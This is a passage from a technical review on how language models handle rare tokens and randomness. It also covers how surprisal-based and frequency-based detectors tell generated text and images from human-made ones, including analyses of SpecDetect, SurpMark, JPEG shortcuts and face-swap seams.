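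They attribute this to the heavy tail. A model has to give some probability to a great many rare tokens, and when it happens to generate one that it barely knows, the text goes off course and the following predictions become less certain. In their simplified version, token number i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, and the model goes off course after any token that occurred only once among m training examples. The chance of generating such a token is proportional to

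m^(1/α − 1).

A thousand times more data makes this chance ten times smaller when α = 1.5, but only halves it when α = 1.1. Cao and colleagues estimated α for three data sets and compared the predicted exponent with how calibration error changed with model size.

| Data | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
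| Short stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The formula requires α to be above 1, so its prediction for Wikipedia is only a rough guide. Qwen2.5 comes in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Over that range, the error roughly halves in prose, where the exponent is −0.13, and falls by more than 80% in code, where it is −0.35. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three data sets are few, but the result agrees with LeBrun's account of models spreading probability too widely.

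Most people use models further trained to follow instructions, and this training has the opposite effect. Cao and colleagues found that it lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, and that the entropy of the largest tuned models was too low. Sampling settings that favour likely tokens involve a similar trade-off. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that successive generations of Qwen base models predicted human behaviour better, but that post-training increasingly harmed this ability.

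### Repetition over long stretches

Rare text also includes long combinations of ordinary words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that English often becomes more predictable as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters, and that models learn these long-range dependencies only gradually.

Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, measured how quickly the variety of character sequences grows with their length. If S_m is the effective number of different sequences of m characters, one of the fitted curves is

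log₂ S_m ∝ m^β.

A larger β means that a text reuses its earlier wording less. Tanaka-Ishii generated 100 long stories with each of four OpenAI models and matched them with human books of similar length. The average β of the human texts was about the same at every length. The average β of the generated texts rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and was well above the human average for both GPT-5 and its smaller version.

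GPT-5 had become comparable to human writers by an older measure based on the longest repeated passage. So newer models no longer repeat long passages too much, but they seem to reuse shorter ones too little. The cause isn't clear, because the four models differ in training as well as size, and the newer ones wrote much longer stories.

Counts of new word sequences are also hard to interpret. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), 17% to 22% of the three-word sequences in generated text were new, compared with 31% in human text, but the models produced more new sequences of over six words than people did. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found nearly the reverse in larger models, whose text had slightly more new sequences of up to four words than human text and fewer longer ones.

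### Random choice

When a user asks for a random number, the correct probabilities are known, as they were in LeBrun's artificial language. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for numbers from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. In one task, the answer should have been 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. Five models had an error of 0.32, about the same as the error from always answering 1.

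Models also produced too little variation in prose. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe people in coats, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in height and seven equally common coat colours. The standard deviations in height were only 0.9 to 5.6 cm, and one model made 96% of the coats green.

These failures aren't direct evidence about rare text. People asked for a random number also choose 7 too often, so a model that imitated human writing perfectly would fail as well. Comparing base models with their tuned versions is more informative. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports the probabilities that OLMo 3, an open model, gives to the digits 0 to 9 when asked for one at random. The entropy of the base model's choice works out at 3.27 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32. The reasoning version gives 69% of the probability to the digit 3, and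 its entropy is 1.46 bits.

Larger models aren't reliably better at random sampling. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that Llama 3.1's output was further from uniform with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, in both base and tuned versions. Gu and colleagues found that size helped only when the prompt supplied a random number for the model to convert. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters could turn that number into a draw from a normal distribution, but smaller ones could not.

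Further training can reduce the bias. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tuned 12 models on requests for random numbers, which typically cut the error on unfamiliar distributions to between a quarter and a half of its original size. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, but some became worse at arithmetic.

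## Does generated text give itself away by containing too few surprises?

Many detectors of generated text assume that people choose improbable words more often than language models do. These detectors usually have no access to the model that may have written a text, so they run the text through another language model, called the proxy, and record the surprisal of each token. The simplest detectors flag texts whose average surprisal is low. Later ones also measure how much surprisal fluctuates along the text, some with a Fourier transform.

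### When the averages should differ

If people write with probabilities P and a detector scores their text with a model M, the average surprisal per token is H(P) + KL(P‖M), the entropy of human text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M. Text generated by M has an average surprisal of H(M). If M matches P exactly, the two averages are equal and the detector cannot distinguish generated text from human text.

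An imperfect model's output can be either more or less surprising under the model than real data. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model gives heads a probability of 80%, real tosses have an average surprisal of 0.52 bits under the model, while tosses generated by the model average 0.72 bits. Text from language models may well be more surprising than real text too, since LeBrun and colleagues found that these models spread probability too evenly.

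However, developers often use truncated sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose a perfect model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to four possible next tokens. Top-p sampling at 0.9 drops the last token and rescales the others to 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158, while people still use the fourth token 5% of the time. The table gives the mean and variance of surprisal under the original probabilities.

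| How the next token is chosen | Mean surprisal (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, as in human text | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Always the likeliest token | 0.69 | 0 |

Truncation lowers the mean by only 9% but cuts the variance almost in half, because the removed token was furthest from the mean. A detector that measures variance could therefore catch truncated text that a detector measuring the mean misses.

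### SpecDetect and Parseval's identity

*SpecDetect* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the log-probabilities of a text's tokens as a signal. The detector subtracts the mean, applies a Fourier transform and adds up the power at all frequencies. A high total suggests a human author. With log-probabilities from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the detector had an average AUC of 0.888 across 12 generators and three kinds of text (news, stories and explanatory answers from Reddit). The average log-probability alone had an AUC of 0.760. A slower version, which compares each text's score with the scores of 100 variants generated by GPT-J, raised the AUC to 0.926.

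The basic detector doesn't need the Fourier transform. If a signal has N values z₁ to z_N with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², Parseval's identity says that its Fourier coefficients Z_k satisfy

Σ|Z_k|² = N Σ z_t² = N²σ².

The total power is the variance times N². SpecDetect adds up the power in only half of the coefficients, but the other half mirror them, so its score is almost exactly N²σ²/2. Shuffling the log-probabilities into a random order would hardly change the score.

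SpecDetect's success therefore does not show that generated text lacks high frequencies. Luo and colleagues also tested features that describe the shape of the spectrum, such as its centre of mass, but human and generated texts overlapped heavily on them. Only the features that measure energy separated the two. A difference in the number of isolated rare words could explain this. Like a click in a silent recording, a single surprising word adds the same power at every frequency, so a text with fewer of them has a lower spectrum throughout.

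The factor of N² also makes the score depend on length. If two texts have the same variance and one is 40% longer, the longer one scores about twice as high and looks more human. The SpecDetect experiments avoided this problem by using human and generated texts of matching length, but a user with texts of different lengths would have to divide each score by N² before comparing them.

### Head tokens and tail tokens

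A year later, much the same group tried to explain why the method works. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, divide the proxy's vocabulary at each position into a head, which contains the most likely tokens up to a total probability of, say, 90%, and a tail, which contains all the others. Let γ be the share of a text's tokens that come from the tail. If log-probabilities have mean μ_h and variance σ_h² in the head, and μ_t and σ_t² in the tail, the law of total variance gives

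σ² = (1 − γ)σ_h² + γσ_t² + γ(1 − γ)(μ_t − μ_h)².

Suppose the head has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and the tail has a mean of −6 and a variance of 2. If people take 15% of their tokens from the tail and a generator takes 8%, the overall variance is 4.34 for people and 2.92 for the generator. About 95% of the difference comes from the last term, which measures the jumps between head and tail.

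Luo and colleagues checked the main assumption with two proxy models, GPT-J and Llama 3. Tokens in human text fell in the tail more often than tokens in generated text in all three English data sets, though the gap was smaller for news. They also assume that human and generated text have the same mean and variance within the head, and likewise within the tail. That can only be approximately true, because truncation removes the most extreme tail tokens first.

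In this model γ also determines the average log-probability, which is μ_h + γ(μ_t − μ_h), or −1.75 for the human text and −1.40 for the generated text in the example. So if the texts differ only in tail use, the variance adds no information beyond the average. When Luo and colleagues analyzed detector scores on stories, one shared component accounted for 84.2% of the variation and the component that set SpecDetect apart accounted for 8.8%, although they call the two kinds of measure mathematically distinct. Variance can still be the better measure in practice. For example, a difficult subject may raise the surprisal of every word by a similar amount, which shifts the average but not the variance.

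The formula also predicts what happens when a generator samples more freely. Luo and colleagues generated text with Llama 2, raising the temperature, top-k and top-p in turn. Every detector got worse, but those based on fluctuations declined more slowly. At temperatures above 1.2, the generated text could fluctuate more than human text, which reversed the detector's ranking. The four-token example shows the same reversal at a temperature of 1.3. A forger can therefore reverse the ranking by raising the temperature, though this makes the writing somewhat worse.

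### What remains when the variance is gone

FourierGPT, an older detector, seems incompatible with SpecDetect's approach. In *Detecting Subtle Differences between Human and Model Languages*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) first standardised the surprisals of each text by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. All texts of the same length then have the same total power, so SpecDetect would give them all the same score, and FourierGPT can use only the shape of the spectrum to tell them apart.

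Xu and colleagues found the clearest difference between human and generated text at the lowest frequencies, which correspond to slow drifts in surprisal along the text. They tested three OpenAI models on three kinds of text. Generated text had more low-frequency power than human text in seven of the nine combinations and less in the other two, GPT-4's stories and news.

The two detectors' results are compatible. Scattered rare words add power evenly across the spectrum, so if a generator uses fewer of them, total power falls, which SpecDetect relies on. Slow drifts then make up a larger share of the remaining power, which raises the low-frequency share, as Xu and colleagues found in most cases. This does not explain the two GPT-4 exceptions.

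The shape of the spectrum was a fairly weak clue. Xu and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier, and the best one for each combination was 58% to 83% accurate. The highest accuracy for answers to biomedical questions, 83% for GPT-4, may be partly due to wording, since the models often began such answers with "Yes" or "No" and none of the 450 human answers did.

In an easier test, FourierGPT had to identify which of two texts a human wrote. It reached 91% accuracy on stories by GPT-3.5, even with a proxy model that predicts each word from only the word before it. But Xu and colleagues chose how many low frequencies to compare separately for each data set, so this figure is probably too high.

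### DivEye's nine statistics

*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) combines several measures of fluctuation in a detector called DivEye. The detector calculates surprisals with GPT-2 and passes nine statistics to a trained classifier. Four are the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how common extreme values are) of the surprisals. Two more are the mean and variance of the differences between successive surprisals. The last three are the variance, entropy and autocorrelation of the second differences, which measure how those differences change from one token to the next.

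Some of these statistics add little. The mean of the first differences is

(S_n − S₁)/(n − 1),

where S₁ and S_n are the surprisals of the first and last tokens, because everything in between cancels. If neighbouring surprisals are uncorrelated, the first differences have a variance of 2σ² and the second differences 6σ², so these two statistics only repeat the variance. They become informative when the surprisal of one token depends on that of its neighbours. In DivEye's classifier, the second-difference statistics had the largest share of the total importance, at 39.4%, which suggests that the order of the surprisals does matter.

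On RAID, a benchmark with 12 generators and eight subject areas, DivEye had an AUC of 0.984 and caught 93.6% of generated texts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Binoculars, a detector that needs no training, had an AUC of 0.844. On a mixed set from MAGE, another benchmark, DivEye's AUC was 0.88, and it labelled 26% of the human texts as generated.

Basani and Chen's explanation for these results is less convincing. They say that a language model chooses each token to maximise likelihood, and conclude that generated text must have a lower mean and variance of surprisal. But training is what maximises likelihood, and the likelihood is that of human text. When the model writes, the usual software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Always taking the likeliest token would produce flat text, as the last row of the four-token table shows, but sampling from a perfect model's full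 distribution reproduces the human mean and variance exactly. With an imperfect model, both of Basani and Chen's inequalities can fail. In the coin example, the model's tosses have both a higher mean surprisal and a higher variance (0.64 against 0.36) than the real ones.

The supporting evidence is a comparison of 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4-Turbo. The GPT-4-Turbo essays had a lower mean and variance of surprisal under GPT-2. Truncation, post-training or the prompt could have caused this difference.

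### Is pre-training, sampling or post-training responsible?

Pre-training alone seems to have the opposite effect. Cao and colleagues found that the predictions of base models have too much entropy, so text sampled from their full distribution should contain too much surprise. They found too little entropy only in the largest instruction-tuned models.

The SpecDetect results support the same conclusion. The table compares Luo and colleagues' AUCs for four generators that had only pre-training with their AUCs for two commercial models that also had post-training.

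| Generator | Training | Average log-probability | SpecDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Base | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Base | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| OPT-2.7B | Base | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Base | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Post-trained | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 | Post-trained | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For base models, the variance of the words' surprise identifies generated text far better than the average does. Experiments of this kind usually restrict open models to the 50 most likely tokens, which would have this effect because it removes the most surprising choices but barely changes the average. For GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3, the average works as well as the variance, possibly because post-training made ordinary words more predictable too. The comparison is only suggestive, because these models differ from the base models in much more than post-training.

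Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, varied the sampling settings. The table gives the AUC of the average log-probability, with GPT-2 Large as the proxy model.

| Generator and text | Default settings | Top-p 0.96 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, news | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-7B, news | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
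| GPT-5-Chat, stories | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Lowering the temperature made text from OPT and Gemma much easier to detect, but for GPT-5-Chat, detectability changed by no more than about two standard deviations across test sets. Post-training may have concentrated GPT-5-Chat's probabilities so strongly that the sampling settings hardly matter. Gu and colleagues saw a similar concentration when they asked the reasoning version of OLMo 3 for random digits.

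Together, these results suggest that truncation and post-training both leave generated text with fewer surprises, and that pre-training does not. A cleaner test would apply one detector to the base and tuned versions of the same model, with and without truncation.

### The right number of surprises in the wrong places

The average log-probability no longer detects text from GPT-5-Chat. In Chen and Khisti's tests, its overall AUC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.62 on stories, but 0.43 on news and 0.44 on encyclopedia passages. An AUC below 0.5 means that the generated texts tended to be more surprising than the human ones.

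Part of the problem may be that the detector scores text with a proxy model. When a model M scores text from a different generator G, the average surprise is H(G) + KL(G‖M). A new generator can have low entropy but write in ways that GPT-2 predicts badly, so a high KL term offsets the low entropy.

Chen and Khisti's own detector, SurpMark, uses the order of the surprisals. It sorts them into six or seven levels, from highly predictable to highly surprising, and counts how often each level follows each other level. The result is a transition matrix, which SurpMark compares with two reference matrices, one from 300 human texts and one from 300 generated texts. The comparison uses a weighted form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

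GJS(A, B) = w KL(A‖m) + (1 − w) KL(B‖m), with m = wA + (1 − w)B,

where A is a reference matrix, B is the matrix of the test text, and w is close to 1 when the reference is much longer than the test text. The score is the divergence from the generated reference minus the divergence from the human one, so a positive score points to a human author. Chen and Khisti prove that this difference is a log-likelihood ratio per token, if each level depends only on the one before it.

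Using more levels preserves more information but leaves fewer examples of each transition. Chen and Khisti bound the error from lost information by a multiple of 1/k for k levels, and the main part of the error from having fewer examples by a multiple of k^(3/2)/√N for N reference tokens. These bounds balance when k is proportional to N^(1/5). With 45,000 reference tokens, N^(1/5) is 8.5, and seven levels worked best.

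The next table gives AUCs averaged over news, stories and encyclopedia passages. Fast-DetectGPT is a widely used detector that compares a text's log-probability with that of alternatives the proxy might have generated.

| Generator | Average log-probability | Fast-DetectGPT | SurpMark, seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models (mean) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
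| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

SurpMark had an advantage here because its generated reference texts came from the same model as the test texts, while the other two detectors had no examples of that model's writing. It still did well when the test set mixed texts from four older models, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.90 depending on the subject area. But a detector with an AUC of 0.81 can still miss most generated texts when false alarms are kept rare. On news by GPT-5-Chat, SurpMark caught only 31% of the generated texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

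The order of the surprisals matters most for GPT-5-Chat, the newest model. When Chen and Khisti used only the share of tokens at each surprisal level, the AUC on GPT-5-Chat's news fell from 0.84 to 0.56. For GPT-J, a base model from 2021, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. The divergence between human text and GPT-5-Chat's news was 0.00006 for the shares and 0.0017 for the transitions between levels. GPT-5-Chat's text thus contains about as many surprises of each size as human text, but in a different order.

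The generated text returns to a highly predictable token straight after a very surprising one more often than human text does. These quick recoveries move power from low to high frequencies, which might explain why Xu and colleagues found less low-frequency power in GPT-4's stories and news. In Chen and Khisti's comparison, FourierGPT scored 0.65 on GPT-5-Chat, better than the average log-probability, but only 0.59 on the nine open models.

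Chen and Khisti attribute the quick recoveries to training that minimises perplexity. Tokenisation might also contribute. Models usually split a long, rare word into several tokens. The first token is surprising and the rest are nearly certain, so a writer who often uses such words will produce many quick recoveries.

Newer models do seem to favour longer words. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from July 2026, rewrite 496 news articles without changing the facts. The rewritten articles had 6% longer words on average and a 32% more diverse vocabulary by a standard measure, but their mean surprisal was 6.5% lower under OPT-125M, a small open model. Average word frequency also fell by 7.6%, though this may mostly reflect fewer words like "the" and "of", which heavily affect the average.

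Text can therefore have a varied vocabulary and still be highly predictable. The contrast with GPT-5-Chat's news, which was slightly more surprising than human news, may come from the task, because a rewrite has to follow its source while a continuation has more freedom. A 6.5% difference in averages over 496 pairs is little indication of how well a detector could classify a single article.

### Short and edited text

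Short texts contain too few rare tokens to distinguish human from generated writing reliably. Suppose again that people take 15% of their tokens from the tail and a generator takes 8%. In a passage of 40 tokens, or about 30 words, the expected number of tail tokens is 6 for a person and 3.2 for the generator, each with a standard deviation of about 2. In 200 tokens the expected numbers are 30 and 16, with standard deviations of about 5 and 4, so the two groups overlap much less.

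In Luo and colleagues' experiments, SpecDetect was weak on 30-word texts but improved more than the averages did as the texts grew to 150 words. Another test used documents that began with human sentences and continued with GPT-3 sentences, each about 20 words long. The average log-probability had an AUC of 0.91 for telling the sentences apart, and SpecDetect had 0.84. With Llama 3 as the proxy instead of GPT-J, the figures were 0.87 and 0.71.

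Text edited by a model poses a different problem because some of the original author's words remain. Luo and colleagues studied this with MixText, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that pairs human texts with versions edited by GPT-4 or Llama 2. For each kind of edit, they measured how often a detector rated the edited version as more machine-like than the original in 300 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

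| Edit | Average log-probability | SpecDetect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 polishes individual words | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-4 writes the last two thirds | 65% | 81% |
| GPT-4 rewrites everything | 41% | 47% |
| Llama 2 polishes individual words | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 2 writes the last two thirds | 81% | 97% |
| Llama 2 rewrites everything | 95% | 80% |

Polishing makes some words more predictable but keeps most of the author's rare words, so the variance hardly changes. When a model writes a long stretch of text, SpecDetect does better than the average. Length could account for part of that result. The 2026 version of the score divides the total power by N, which gives Nσ², so a completion shorter than the original would look more machine-made even if the variance were the same.

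Both measures failed on GPT-4's full rewrites. By average log-probability, 59% of the rewrites looked more human than the human originals. Adding deliberate mistakes is an even easier way to disguise generated text, because typing errors produce very improbable tokens. When GPT-4 added typing errors and bad grammar to generated texts, the altered version looked more human by average log-probability in 97% of pairs.

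The largest test of partly machine-written text is in Chinese. For *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used six language models to make more than 240,000 continued, partly replaced, rewritten or newly generated versions of 5,000 human texts. SpecDetect was the best of ten detectors that need no training. On continuations, its AUC was 0.895, compared with 0.743 for average log-probability. SpecDetect's AUC fell to 0.763 when a model lightly rewrote the whole text, and to 0.748 when a model replaced 15% to 35% of it in two or three separate places. The trained detector that did best on continuations dropped further, from 0.979 on continuations to 0.668 on light rewriting.

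The machine-written versions in this benchmark were 0.6 to 1.4 times as long as their human sources, so SpecDetect's dependence on length may have affected its scores. Comparing the variance directly would show how much of its lead comes from the fluctuations rather than length.

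## How much of the evidence survives fair test data, compression and editing?

Researchers often train detectors on photographs and generated images that differ in ways unrelated to generation. In many public collections, the photographs are JPEG files, which discard some fine detail to save space, and the generated images are PNG files, which store every pixel exactly. A detector can score well on such a collection by detecting traces of JPEG compression at high frequencies, and researchers could not tell from the score whether it had detected those traces or badly generated noise.

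In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found this mismatch in GenImage and five other collections. They trained ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, on GenImage and compressed the generated test images. Even at quality 95 out of 100, the network labelled many of them as real. This might have happened because compression destroyed genuine traces of generation, so they also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. The table shows how many of these photographs a detector trained on Midjourney images recognised as real.

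| JPEG quality | Photographs recognised as real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.5% |
| 95 | 94.8% |
| 90 | 98.9% |
| 80 | 99.95% |
| 60 | 100% |

The detector had evidently learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign that an image is real. It could also use image size as a shortcut. GenImage's generated pictures come in four fixed sizes, while its photographs come in many. ResNet50 first resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the amount of resizing. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs that were about the same size as the generated images in their training data.

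Grommelt and colleagues then trained on images with the same JPEG quality, similar sizes and the same mix of subjects. Average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer, although the training set was less than a quarter of its original size. GenImage therefore contains real traces of generation, which the shortcuts had kept the networks from learning properly. But these traces were fragile under compression. When the researchers matched only the JPEG quality in training and compressed the test images at quality 80, ResNet50's accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 50.6% when it was trained on the original data.

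The bedroom pictures that Ricker and colleagues used have the same format mismatch. Compression mostly removes high-frequency energy, so compressing the photographs would make the generated images seem to have too much of it. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to explain the deficit they found in images from diffusion models, though it may have added to the surplus they found in those from GANs.

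### Pairing photographs with their own copies

Real and fake images can differ in subject and style even when their formats and sizes match. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues avoided this by making every fake from a photograph. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that normally fills in a masked area of a picture. With an empty mask, it regenerates the whole picture with the same content. They made about 309,000 fakes from 51,517 photographs, including some with an object replaced.

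The same network was trained on several kinds of fakes and tested on images from seven generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and on images from Facebook, Reddit and X.

| Fake images in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Photographs passed through the autoencoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Photographs regenerated by diffusion | 0.947 | 81.4% |
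| Regenerated, some with replaced objects | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| Regenerated, with more varied replacements and added distortions | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Pairing the images raised accuracy by 19 percentage points but hardly changed the AUC. The network trained on unpaired images already ranked most fakes above most photographs, but its threshold was wrong for the new data. A detector with poor accuracy on fair data may therefore still have found useful evidence.

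Fifteen earlier detectors averaged between 43% and 76% on the same test. NPR, which looks for relations between neighbouring pixels that upsampling creates, had a balanced accuracy of 0.6% on DALL-E 3 and 0.4% on Adobe's Firefly. Guessing would give 50%, so NPR must have found a consistent difference between real and generated images but assigned the labels the wrong way round. File history is an obvious possible explanation, because the photographs in that part of the test were uncompressed, but Guillaro and colleagues didn't test it.

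### When the copy has more detail than the photograph

Pairing real images with reconstructed copies can introduce a new mismatch. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, passed JPEG photographs through the autoencoders of several Stable Diffusion models and found that the copies had more high-frequency energy than the originals. They think the autoencoder restores the kind of fine detail that compression removes. SAFE, a detector that uses high frequencies, flagged 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a narrow band of the highest frequencies.

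Their remedy, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), makes each fake in three steps:

1. Pass a photograph through the autoencoder.
2. Apply a cosine transform to the photograph and the copy, and replace the copy's coefficients above a chosen horizontal or vertical frequency with those of the photograph.
3. Average the result with the photograph, pixel by pixel, in random proportions.

The best threshold was 0.5. If this means half the frequency range along each axis, only the lowest quarter of the coefficients still come from the autoencoder. The other three quarters are the same in the photograph and the fake, so the detector can't learn to tell them apart by the amount of fine detail.

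DDA nevertheless outperformed the other detectors. The table gives its balanced accuracy on GenImage, where the generated images were compressed like the photographs, and on two collections from the web. UnivFD is a linear classifier on CLIP features, and AlignedForensics trains on autoencoder copies without matching their frequencies.

| Detector | GenImage, formats matched | WildRF (Reddit, Facebook, X) | Chameleon (web) |
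|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 51.5% | 63.5% | 59.9% |
| UnivFD | 64.1% | 55.3% | 50.7% |
| AlignedForensics | 79.0% | 80.1% | 71.0% |
| DDA | 95.5% | 95.1% | 74.3% |

SAFE scored 50.3% on the matched GenImage, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues' own network scored 86.2% when trained on plain autoencoder copies, and making the high frequencies identical and averaging the pixels added 9.3 points. Since the detector improved when it could no longer use the amount of high-frequency energy, it must rely mostly on lower frequencies or on how well the fine detail fits the rest of the picture.

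DDA did much worse on Chameleon, where many of the photographs have been heavily processed. Chen and colleagues also noticed that some smartphone photographs contain artifacts like those of generated images, probably because phones now use AI to enhance pictures. Adding fair test data won't solve this problem, because such photographs are partly the output of a neural network.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* that a detector trained on reconstructions may learn traces of the reconstruction process, because a reconstruction begins with a real image, whereas a generator starts from noise. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) calls the remaining problem "artifact bias" and adds copies made by SRGAN, a GAN that restores image detail, to the training data.

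### Seams around swapped faces

Many face deepfakes are mostly genuine, like human text that a model has polished. A program generates a new face and pastes it into a real frame by alpha blending,

I = M · F + (1 − M) · B,

where F is the new face, B is the original frame, and the mask M falls from 1 inside the face to 0 outside it. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, argue that face-forgery detectors mainly look for the seam this leaves.

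One test of detectors trained on FaceForensics++, the most common training set in this field, used only real faces and no generator. Each "fake" was a face that had been altered slightly and blended back into its own photograph. Two of the detectors, ForAda and GenD, separated these images from the untouched originals with average AUCs of 0.974 and 0.976.

In another test, the researchers brightened a real face and pasted it back. GenD reached an AUC above 0.96 with a 10% change in brightness when the pasted face had a sharp edge, but only with a change of about 60% when the edge was blurred. The grain inside the face was the same in both versions, so GenD was responding to the edge.

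Yermakov and colleagues also added self-blended faces to the training data and labelled them as real, which teaches a network that a seam is not a sign of forgery. The mean AUC on 15 test sets fell substantially, from 0.893 to 0.828, but this still leaves plenty of other evidence, some of which could come from the generated texture. On one set of faces generated from scratch, which have no seams, GenD's AUC was 0.239, meaning it usually ranked the generated faces as more genuine than the real ones.

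The seam around a pasted face is a predictable edge, and it comes from the pasting rather than from a generator's failure to model noise. High detection scores on pasted faces are therefore poor evidence that generators get skin texture or camera noise wrong.

### What large vision models respond to

Detectors based on large pretrained vision models are among the best on fair data, and they seem to depend even less on pixel-level noise. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva added a linear classifier to DINOv3, a vision model with 7 billion parameters, and trained only the classifier, using format-matched GenImage photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The classifier's AUC averaged 0.988 over ten generators and was 1.00 for PixelDiT, which generates pixels directly, without an autoencoder.

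Their detector first shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which removes most of the fine detail from a large picture. It remained fairly accurate on images compressed at quality 55. Passing photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder lowered the share it recognised as real only from 97.9% to 95.5%, so the detector can't be relying much on the traces the decoder leaves.

In the experiment where swapping low frequencies changed the verdict, the researchers made each copy by running Stable Diffusion's process partway backwards from the photograph, which adds noise, and then forwards again. The detector's score rose quickly as they ran the process further back, well before the copies looked noticeably different from the photograph.

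They also measured how varied the copies were on the model's compressed grid. If λ_j is the variance along mode j, and p_j is that mode's share of the total variance, the effective dimensionality is

ED = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j).

Effective dimensionality is the exponential of the entropy of the modes' shares of variance. Two modes with equal variance give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The copies had less total variance than the photographs and a lower effective dimensionality. Generated images lack variety in this sense, but each cell of the grid covers many pixels, so the missing variety is coarser than film grain. The analysis covers only two versions of Stable Diffusion, and Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva don't yet know how the diffusion process causes the loss.

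Xu and colleagues built a detector without training it on any generated images. They used a model that turns both pictures and text into embeddings. They subtracted the embedding of "a real image" from that of "an AI-generated image" to get a direction w, then scored each picture by how far its embedding z lies along that direction:

s = ⟨z, w⟩.

The mean AUC over 24 test sets was 0.957 with PE-Core, a recent vision–language model, and 0.557 with an older CLIP model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer model's training data included more generated pictures with captions identifying them as generated. The features it associates with the phrase "AI-generated image" could include style and subject as well as traces of generation. In a similar model, real paintings and 3D renders scored higher than photographs.

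That model's scores also changed with file format. When Xu and colleagues saved the same 80 photographs in 132 other combinations of size and compression, the average score typically shifted by about 0.9 standard deviations. Large vision models can still be sensitive to compression, even if they make good use of low frequencies. The full detector, SaySee, uses more detailed descriptions and subtracts an estimate of the format's effect from each score.

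### What JPEG and resizing remove

JPEG compression is especially destructive to noise. It uses a cosine transform to turn each 8 × 8 block of pixels into 64 coefficients, which range from the average brightness to the finest checkerboard. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to a whole number, so any coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero.

Suppose a smooth patch of sky has random grain with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels. The transform spreads this grain evenly, so the grain in every coefficient also has a standard deviation of 2. The table uses the example step sizes from the JPEG standard, scaled in the usual way for each quality setting.

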